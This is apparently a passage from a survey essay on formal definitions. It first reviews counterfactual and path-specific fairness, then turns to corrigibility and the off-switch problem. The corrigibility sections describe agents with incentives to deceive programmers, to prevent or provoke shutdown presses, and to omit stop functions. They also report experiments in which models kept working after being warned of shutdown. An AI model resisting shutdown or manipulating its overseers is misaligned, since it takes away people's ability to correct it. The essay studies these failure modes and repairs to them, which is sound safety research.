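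Kusner's team warned that their method requires counterfactual assumptions, which are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They told readers to treat any such causal model as provisional.

### Accepting some causal paths and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of race, including effects that some people would accept. Path-specific fairness removes only the effects that travel along causal paths somebody has judged unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain it with a model of college admissions. An applicant's race (A) affects their educational opportunities (O). Opportunities affect both how well prepared they are (M) and their test score (T), and preparation also affects the score. The committee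 sees only race and score when it makes its decision (D). Race can therefore affect the decision directly, or through either of these paths:

A → O → M → T → D

A → O → T → D

A committee might accept the path through preparation, because preparation matters for college. It might forbid the other one, which could reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the questions. To check a decision, an analyst keeps the applicant's preparation as it is, recalculates the test score with the opportunities that the applicant would have had as a member of another race, and looks at the decision that follows. If Π is the set of forbidden paths and W is the set of facts that define similar applicants, path-specific fairness requires

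E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W].

This means that changing race along the forbidden paths must not change the admission rate of similar applicants. When Π contains every path from A to D and W contains everything the committee sees, the definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

### Fair policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort causal definitions into two families, according to whether the hypothetical change is to a person's race or sex or to the decision. Counterfactual and path-specific fairness belong to the first family. The second includes counterfactual equalised odds, which requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would fare alike if admitted,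 would fare alike if rejected, and share certain other characteristics. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted.

A lottery that admits every applicant with the same probability satisfies four of these five definitions, because race cannot affect anyone's chances by any path. Only counterfactual predictive parity can fail, because the rejected applicants are a random sample and any difference in graduation rates between the groups remains among them. So the definitions don't guarantee a sensible policy, and the designer has to add a goal.

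The goal in the paper is a utility for admitting an applicant with characteristics x:

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1[applicant belongs to the under-represented group].

The last term is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight a stakeholder puts on diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every such stakeholder prefers another policy that the college could adopt within the same limit on places. The main theorem is that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is dominated in this way. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each of the five definitions produced fewer graduates and less diversity than an available alternative.

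The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalised odds. Every efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits the applicants above it. If admission rates among future graduates must be equal, one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both, so at most one policy remains. That policy satisfies the definition only if it also happens to equalise admission rates among people who would not graduate, and moving a few of those people across a cut-off would break that equality. The problem is again inframarginality. It does not come from causal reasoning, because the paper proves the same result for ordinary equalised odds.

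The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution, meaning that any exceptions together have zero volume. If applicants and their outcomes come in m combinations, a distribution is a list of m shares that add up to 1, which can be represented as a point in a shape with m − 1 dimensions. The exceptions have zero volume in that shape, just as a diagonal line has zero area in a square. A point picked at random from the square has zero probability of being on the diagonal, even though the diagonal contains infinitely many points. The paper extends this idea to infinitely many combinations. The theorem puts no lower limit on the loss, so it does not imply that 99% of colleges would lose a great deal.

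"Every stakeholder" also means a narrow group here, who all rank applicants of the same race in the same order and differ only in how much they value diversity. The group excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence admission, however many students graduate, so the theorem gives such a person no reason to reconsider.

### When everybody must have the same chance

A further theorem shows that, in the admissions example, counterfactual fairness again requires a lottery in which the college admits all applicants with the same probability, whatever their scores. Path-specific fairness requires the same if W includes everything the committee sees.

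An example with two races and two scores shows how the proof works. Suppose white applicants with high scores have the highest chance of admission of any group, 90%. If they had been black, some would have had high scores and some low ones, and fairness requires their average chance to be 90% then as well. No black applicant has a chance above 90%, so the average can reach 90% only if black applicants have exactly that chance at both scores. White applicants with low scores would therefore have had a 90% chance if they had been black, whichever score they got, so fairness requires that they have a 90% chance too.

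This argument assumes that every score is possible in the counterfactual. If changing race would move everybody's score by the same amount c, the college could use two cut-offs that differ by c and still satisfy the definition. The argument also assumes that race affects everything else the committee sees. If the file included age, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit people by age, though still not by score. The theorem does not cover versions of path-specific fairness in which W leaves out some of what the committee sees, although the Pareto result usually does. Neither theorem covers counterfactual predictive parity. For that definition, the paper proves dominance only for a particular family of distributions in which the under-represented group has the lower average graduation rate.

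Nilforoshan and colleagues think that constant shifts are rare in reality, which seems right for test scores, but analysts often assume them. Level 3 in the law school study assumes one, and so does the red car model, where race adds α to everybody's X. The Pareto theorem also excludes such models, because its conditions rule out an exact relation between actual and counterfactual scores. So neither result applies under the assumption of a constant shift, but both could apply if that assumption is false.

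Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, agrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a coin flip satisfies the definition. Silva doesn't consider this a flaw, arguing that accuracy is a separate matter for the designer. Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. For example, a college could predict grades in a counterfactually fair way and then reserve some places for disadvantaged students. The theorems are about decisions, but the 2017 paper made it easy to apply the definition to decisions, and Silva concedes that its abstract used the two words interchangeably.

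### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) make a different criticism in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor always satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. If so, the causal definition adds nothing to demographic parity, the simpler definition it was supposed to improve on.

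Their trivial modification is to call the predictor's output the latent variable U and let the new prediction equal U. Demographic parity ensures that U is independent of race, and changing race in the model doesn't change U, so the prediction stays the same. This step is valid only because Rosenblatt and Witter let themselves choose the causal model after seeing the predictor. They acknowledge this and accept that the result fails when someone else supplies the model. But with that freedom almost any predictor would pass, and even the bank that meets demographic parity by lending to one group's unqualified applicants would be counterfactually fair if someone described its decisions as a latent trait.

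Silva argues that the model has to describe how the data really arose, and gives an example in which a predictor satisfies demographic parity but may not be counterfactually fair. Test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the predictor is the number of standard deviations by which applicants exceed their own group's average. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity. For an applicant two standard deviations above average, the counterfactual prediction depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score the same person would have got in the other. If ρ is 1, the prediction stays at 2 and is fair, but if ρ is 0.5, the counterfactual prediction averages only 1. No one can measure ρ, because each person has a score in only one group.

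In the same example, if X = A + ε and each person keeps the same ε in every counterfactual, the predictor X − A satisfies both definitions. If each person instead has a separate error for each group, so that X = A + ε_A, the same predictor still satisfies demographic parity but need not be counterfactually fair. No experiment could distinguish these two cases, so demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under a strong and untestable causal assumption.

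The claim that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity has much better support than the converse. Lemma 2 in the supplement to the 2017 paper states that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine all the background factors it uses, and if any observed variables it uses are independent of A given those factors. The supplement also calls counterfactual fairness "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity". Silva accepts the implication for predictors that depend only on background factors unrelated to A, and admits that the original discussion should have been clearer.

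In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programs admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people, and within departments the rates did not differ significantly. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) assume that sex affects the choice of department and that sex and department may both affect admission. They prove that in this model counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Unequal overall admission rates therefore violate counterfactual fairness, even if every department treated men and women alike.

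The 2017 supplement had already covered this case too, with a path-dependent version of the definition that treats the choice of department as acceptable. Bhadane and colleagues show that testing this version amounts to checking whether admission is independent of sex within each department, and the Berkeley data give no reason to reject fairness on that test. So of the two causal definitions, only the basic one leads to the same conclusion as demographic parity at Berkeley.

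Even the comparison within departments assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The same researchers looked at 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated with distinction, and the gap persisted within fields. The data point to unfairness if there are no hidden factors, but if there are, data on gender, field and distinction alone could not show whether the awards were unfair.

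Counterfactual fairness also matches different group measures depending on where the bias came from. Anthis and Veitch consider cases in which group and true outcome have no causal link. If race affects only whether police record a crime, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. It is equivalent to equalised odds if group and outcome both affect who is included in the data, and to calibration if group and the predictors affect inclusion. The claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically demographic parity" therefore holds at best for the first kind of data.

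### Checking the critics' evidence

Rosenblatt and Witter also used the law school data to compare the three levels from the 2017 paper with two simple benchmarks and a model without fairness constraints. One benchmark rescales each group's results to a common average and spread. The other takes each person's percentile within their own group and assigns them the result at that percentile in the whole population. They report in their abstract that both benchmarks beat all three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

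Reviewers at a major AI conference had accepted the paper, but its own figures contradict the claim about accuracy. Level 3 had an error of 0.908, lower than the benchmarks' 0.919 and 0.921, though it did badly on demographic parity. The experiment also didn't really test Level 1. Variables unaffected by race and sex hardly ever exist, so the researchers substituted a model that merely leaves out race and sex, the approach Kusner and colleagues had rejected as unfair. Silva adds that an algorithm can fail because its causal model is wrong, which wouldn't discredit the definition.

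A claimed refutation of a definition can thus be wrong for the same reasons as the definition, so it needs the same testing. Silva's reply also contains a slip, though its argument still holds. Its numerical example sets both group averages to 1 and then uses the formula for averages of 0.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) offer another attempted counterexample, which is harder to judge, in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. They point out that most models in this literature treat group membership as if it were randomly assigned. For law school applicants, this means that the men who applied would, if born female, have had the same spread of grades as the women who applied. But in the 1950s, many of those men would never have reached college had they been born female. They then imagine an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study but who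 still earns good marks. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional candidate as an average applicant without the disability.

Silva finds this puzzling, because if the model specifies that nobody would do worse without the disability, a disabled candidate should rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same marks. Each side seems to be right about a different model. If only exceptional disabled students apply, their marks may match those of other applicants, and a standard model fitted to applicants would show no disadvantage to correct. Silva's version works because the modeller adds knowledge about people who never applied.

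### What it means to change a person's race

Every calculation so far has changed A and recalculated the rest. When A is race, it's not obvious what changing it involves. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a black defendant whom a court rates as high risk, and ask which counterfactual makes him white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents. Those parents might have raised him in the same mostly black neighbourhood or in a different one. Each choice could change his schooling, work and arrest record, and therefore whether the risk score counts as fair.

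Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) go further in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* and argue that the method can require an incoherent theory of what race is. It involves imagining a version of a person who differs only in race and its effects, as though race were a separable feature. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises a related objection from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, that such counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour.

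Kusner and colleagues had answered an early form of this objection in 2017. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible, though nobody could make them all together. They also consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and they cite experiments that change the names on job applications. Those experiments are well defined, but they alter only an employer's perception of race. They don't measure the effects of race on schooling or housing over a lifetime, which counterfactual fairness was designed to remove.

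*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes using "backtracking" counterfactuals instead. The analyst keeps the causal laws fixed and considers which background circumstances would have to differ for the person to belong to another group, so nobody has to imagine changing race alone. Someone still has to decide which circumstances are plausible, which is much the same question as the one about Bob's parents.

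Even so, people still use the original definition. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it over demographic parity because a university could satisfy demographic parity even if the women it admitted were only those who had faced the fewest barriers. The paper argues that counterfactual fairness corrects for the barriers each applicant faced, "within the assumed causal graph".

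## Shutdown buttons and the attempt to define corrigibility

Corrigibility has a different history from fairness, because the researchers who first wrote formal conditions for it also published the reasons their own formula failed. The idea behind that formula goes back to *Utility indifference*, in which Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Its makers have wired it to explosives, and someone is ready to press the detonator if it turns against them. A clever AI would first take control of the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it gains nothing by interfering with them.

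Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives when X = 1. Take all the possible worlds ω that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be their average utility if X = 1 and U₀ their average utility if X = 0. The AI's utility function u then becomes

v(ω) = u(ω) − U₁ + U₀ if X = 1, and v(ω) = u(ω) otherwise.

If the AI expects a utility of 80 when it survives and 5 when it doesn't, the formula adds 75 to every world in which it is destroyed. Both cases are then worth 80 on average, so the AI gains nothing by changing its odds of survival. The method is attractive because nobody needs to understand u to apply it.

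Armstrong warned that the probability of X should stay fixed, which is why a quantum measurement is better than a guess about the future. He also warned that the formula would divide zero by zero if the AI worked out that X = 0 was impossible, and that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the indifference but change its other goals in ways that defeat the purpose.

### Five desiderata for a shutdown button

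Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, replaced the random event with a button that programmers can press. (Armstrong was one of the four authors.) Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and takes a final action a₂, such as shutting down. There are two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal task, and the programmers may have got it wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

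1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

It is easy to make a simple program stop, but harder to stop an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building another agent that has no button. Soares and colleagues chose to study shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction and so the easiest to study. They did not expect anyone to fit real machines with such buttons.

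The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed utility c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 from its task and thinks a press is 50% likely. It can reduce that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, but doing so lowers the task's utility to 9. If c is 0, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it is honest and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it deceives them, so it deceives them.

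A high payoff causes the opposite problem. Suppose c is 20 and the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90%, which again lowers its payoff without a press from 10 to 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and provoking a press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. An agent that can't reach the button itself might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

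In this example, neither trick benefits the agent if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. But if using a trick lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, so the more easily an agent can manipulate people, the more exactly its designers must set the payoff. They would have to match it to what the agent expects from carrying on, and that expectation keeps changing. For example, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown at first and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid it.

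### Deriving the correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's method, so that the payoff adjusts itself. The combined function is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does. The correction f has to make the two cases equally good for every first action:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁].

Since f(a₁) is a fixed number once the agent has acted, it can come out of the average, which gives

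f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

If v(a₁) stands for E[U_N | no press; a₁], the expected utility of an action is now P(no press) × v(a₁) + P(press) × v(a₁), which equals v(a₁) whatever the probability of a press. In the earlier example, honesty is worth 10 and each of the tricks is worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. After a press, f(a₁) adds the same amount to every remaining option, so the agent chooses between them according to U_S and shuts down.

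### The coin and the construction site

The same paper shows how the correction fails. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. By the rule above, building the arm is worth 10, so the agent builds it.

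The arm does not affect the coin. It works because the correction gives the agent, after a press, the utility it would have expected without one, and with the arm in place "no press" means "heads". The agent could accept a gamble with one chance in a thousand of winning 10, arrange a press in the other 999 cases, and value the gamble at 10. This incentive to arrange a press violates desideratum 3. Similarly, if something would press the button on heads, the agent has an incentive to remove it, which violates desideratum 2. If programmers tended to shut the agent down whenever it got what it wanted, the agent would have an incentive to remove that tendency.

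Armstrong's original conditions exclude this case because they require X to be independent of earlier events, and the arm makes the press depend on the coin. A press is certain after tails, so the 2010 formula then divides zero by zero.

The other failure concerns desideratum 4. Suppose an agent on a construction site is writing software for its heavy machinery and could include a function that stops the machines when somebody presses the button. Including it would lower the agent's task score by 0.01, while omitting it would lower U_S by 1,000 in a shutdown. If the agent omits the function, the correction rises by 1,000.01, which offsets the damage and adds the 0.01 gained on the task, so the agent omits it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the damage.

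They trace the failure to a tension between desiderata 4 and 5. Before the button is pressed, an agent that maximises exactly U_N devotes no resources to stop functions unless U_N happens to reward them. Desideratum 4 requires it to devote some, but it is unclear how much. The requirement can't be to maintain stop functions "at all costs", because the agent might then use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 leaves room for an exception, so this is not an impossibility result, but someone would have to specify how large the exception is.

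The paper itself reports these flaws. Its abstract calls the problem "wide-open", and the paper adds that even U_S is hard to write down, because it is unclear whether an agent in the middle of a building project should freeze its cranes at once or keep running for days to dismantle what it has built. The paper suggests that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem and describes the successor problem as harder.

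### What other researchers adopted

People who cite the 2015 paper have mostly adopted the term "corrigibility" and a list of requirements, though the list varies. The paper gives both five desiderata and an informal definition in four parts. Under the informal definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. Honesty appears only in this definition, and the requirement that the agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed appears only among the desiderata. Two later authors can therefore both claim to have made an agent corrigible but mean different things.

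Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* starts from the informal definition and lists several research agendas that made corrigible systems a goal. The researchers who later proposed their own formulas knew about the published failures and tried to avoid them.

### Holtman's repair

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the idea of indifference but changed when the correction is calculated. The agent computes it in the state x in which the button has just gone down:

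f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here V_N(x) is the total reward the agent could still expect from x if it carried on as normal, and V_S(x) is what it could expect if it behaved as the button requires. The formula no longer depends on what the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button. When Holtman simulated the 2015 formula, the agent could often predict a press with certainty, which made the correction undefined, much as Armstrong had warned.

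The test case is a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. Once people press a button, petrol cars count as −2 instead. In each period the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. The simulated agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press when it had no correction, but never lobbied with Holtman's correction.

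Holtman claims to satisfy all five desiderata and a sixth, that the agent maintains the equipment it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. Holtman proves desiderata 1 and 5, assuming that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of its world depend on which reward function it has. Desiderata 2 and 3 rely on engineers to make pressing or disabling the button leave the agent worse off. For desideratum 4, an added penalty stops the simulated agent from building a second petrol-car line that cannot be stopped. The penalty doesn't cover a subordinate agent that makes only engines. For that case, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will generally prefer subordinates they can redirect.

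The coin problem also remains in a milder form. In one simulation, the agent can build the arm for free and then gamble on making 20 cars or none instead of the usual 10. An agent using the 2015 formula gambles even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent ignores the arm and considers only the odds, so it gambles once they reach 50%. Whenever it loses, the arm it built presses the button. Holtman acknowledges in the appendix that this violates desideratum 3. He also mentions a later result in which an agent that provably meets all six conditions still lobbies for other reasons.

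Holtman could complete the proof only by assuming that the world does not respond to which reward function the agent carries. Holtman then found a further flaw, because an agent could gain by making this assumption false. The agent could build a device that would sabotage electric-car production on detecting the shutdown reward function. This lowers V_S(x) and raises the compensation, even if the device never operates in the real world. A revised formula removes both the incentive and the need for the assumption.

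Holtman blamed part of the 2015 paper's failure on a model that places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. He later complained in an online discussion that the paper had created a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. By then the diagnosis had changed to the formula's use of a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. The complaint is fair insofar as some readers take the paper for an impossibility proof. The paper proves only that particular formulas fail, and it also suggests the counterfactual repair.

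### Using counterfactuals instead

*Human Control* includes a method of this kind called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of asking what happens in the cases where nobody presses the button, the agent imagines setting the button by hand, once to each position, and maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" marks a change imposed from outside. Setting the button to "no press" leaves the coin at fifty-fifty, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. On the construction site, the stop function costs 0.01 in the first term and gains 1,000 in the second, so the agent writes it. The agent is no longer a pure maximiser of U_N, and the scale of U_S now determines how much it will spend on staying shutdownable. Designers still have to choose that scale.

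Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. Their own definition, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The agent must shut down with certainty if a person requests it (obedience). The person must request shutdown whenever it is better, given the available information, than letting the agent continue (vigilance). Shutting down must also have an expected utility of at least zero for the person (caution), which prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

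They prove that such an agent benefits the person on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth zero or more.

Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility. This is a weakness because, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, anyone who could write that utility down could instead just build an agent to maximise it. They offer an algorithm that satisfies the definition, but it needs this information as an input. The definition also allows some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the total effect was good.

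Carey and Everitt show why obedience matters separately from good results. A chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite. If it has read the user correctly, it shuts down exactly when the user would want it to. But if the user's wishes change so that they want to be obeyed, the same behaviour fails them. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to never obstructing the user in this way, provided the change of wishes doesn't make the user less vigilant.

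Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive attempts to update it. To build such a goal, Hudson first gives the agent a way to reject updates without penalty. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it rejected updates. Its immediate reward is that prediction, plus a small bonus for accepting updates, and it optimizes only for the current step's reward.

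Suppose a task is worth 10 points and unplugging the off-switch subtracts 1. The original agent does best by going ahead with the task and ignoring any request to stop. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting requests, going ahead and accepting them is worth 10.1 points, compared with 10 for going ahead and ignoring them and at most 9.1 for unplugging the switch. The arm doesn't help the agent either, because an agent that values its actions as if it rejected updates doesn't benefit from a button press on tails.

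The proof of corrigibility requires that preventing updates has no value in itself under the original goal. The claim that performance does not suffer also assumes that the world reacts to the agent in the same way whatever its goal is, apart from the chance that the goal persists. As with Holtman's agent, disrupting the button must have some downside for the agent, since nothing in the method discourages blocking the signal when doing so has no downside. The extension to other agents assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible ones, which is a large part of what desideratum 4 required. Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds, but not on language models. In one grid world, the agent should disable an illegitimate shutdown signal and accept a legitimate one. It usually did, while agents trained in other ways almost never did.

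### Nayebi's impossibility result and ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the problem is the use of a single reward. The paper's first result is that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain a shutdown action that gives zero reward from then on, a "rewire" action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and catastrophic states to which the reward function mistakenly assigns positive reward.

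The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Shutdown is assumed to yield zero reward, so the agent is like the one whose fixed payoff was too low, and the result doesn't apply to an agent that is compensated for shutting down. Rewiring is attractive only if the agent values the rewards it will receive afterwards. Holtman's agents would see no gain in rewiring, because they judge the future by their present reward function. The proposition therefore rules out a naive design, but corrigible agents with a single utility function remain possible.

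Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (a version of attainable utility preservation) and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower items can never outweigh deference. For example, suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task utility is between −1 and 1. Asking for approval scores +1 for deference and acting alone scores −1, a difference of 14 points after weighting. If the off-switch is already untouched, acting alone cannot raise that score. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 13, so the agent asks for approval.

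Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and that it puts all of these ahead of the task. Asking before every action keeps an assistant safe but makes it slow. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an obedient assistant can do harm if the person approves harmful actions.

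The theorem limits the probability of failure over many decisions in a row, even when the agent has learned its five scores imperfectly. Successors satisfy desideratum 4 because the model assumes that every new agent copies the five utilities. But the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Tγ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor and T is the sum of the weights, with the task counted at its maximum. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on low impact, and T is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1−γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be below 1/9. The theorem covers only agents for which a reward one step ahead counts for less than about 11% of a reward now. Holtman's simulations used a discount factor of 0.9.

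The 2025 abstract describes the work as the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. In a workshop version published in February 2026, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, a standard model of an assistant deciding whether to let a person turn it off. That version also changes the baseline against which the impact penalty compares the agent's action, from a world that stands still to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for one step.

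### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's objections

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the shutdown problem to three requirements: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause one.

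The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes and is indifferent when probability shifts between equally good ones. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not the act itself.

Thorstad accepts the first five for the sake of argument but objects to the use of the last. In Thornley's model, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes will see a difference between complying with the request and tampering after it. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

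Thorstad makes similar objections to other arguments that agents will resist shutdown. One such argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people, and that what helps one of them may not serve the whole set. In a formal argument, Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with its training. Thorstad thinks this is like expecting somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes to be quite likely to steal an albino one.

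These replies work best for agents whose goals are roughly right. The 2015 paper sought corrigibility for the case in which the programmers got U_N wrong. An agent with a badly wrong goal may understand that people fear an outcome as a disaster and still not count it as one. Thorstad recognises that defenders could assume such indifference to human wishes, and asks them to state and defend that assumption. The disagreement is therefore about how wrong the goals of future systems are likely to be, which none of these theorems addresses.

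He also objects to the price of Thornley's own solution. The theorem applies only to agents that prefer one side of the button to the other, so Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in grid worlds to behave this way. They measured neutrality as

−Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l),

where L is the length of the game. This is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

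But suppose a game pays 1 coin if it ends early and 100 if the agent presses a button to extend it. A perfectly neutral agent extends the game half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always extends it and collects 100. Both get perfect usefulness scores, because each collects every coin available in whatever time it has. Thorstad notes that the gap can grow without limit, and that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Some of this loss is intended, since the design is meant to stop agents from prolonging their own operation. The loss is harder to justify where people would have been glad to let the agent continue. Hudson raises a different worry, that such an agent's choices can depend heavily on what it expects in very unlikely cases.

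### Measuring resistance to shutdown

Experiments might show whether systems resist shutdown, but they need a definition of resistance. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

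Schlatter and colleagues then added a prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown. The rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when they specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and 2% when they added that it took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, challenged the interpretation in 2025. When they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep using the command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence about cases where both the request and its reason are clear. The measure counts every answer after the warning as resistance,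 so it cannot distinguish a model avoiding shutdown from one finishing its task.

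## The off-switch game and deference under uncertainty

Armstrong's correction and the formulas that followed it compensate an agent for shutting down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot learns that its plan was probably bad.

In the off-switch game, a robot makes a single decision about an action that would be worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

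### Why an uncertain robot waits

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields whichever of U and 0 is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose before it knows U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). But max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than E[U] or less than 0:

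E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Even a robot that is 99% sure of +10 gains by waiting, since the expected value is 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

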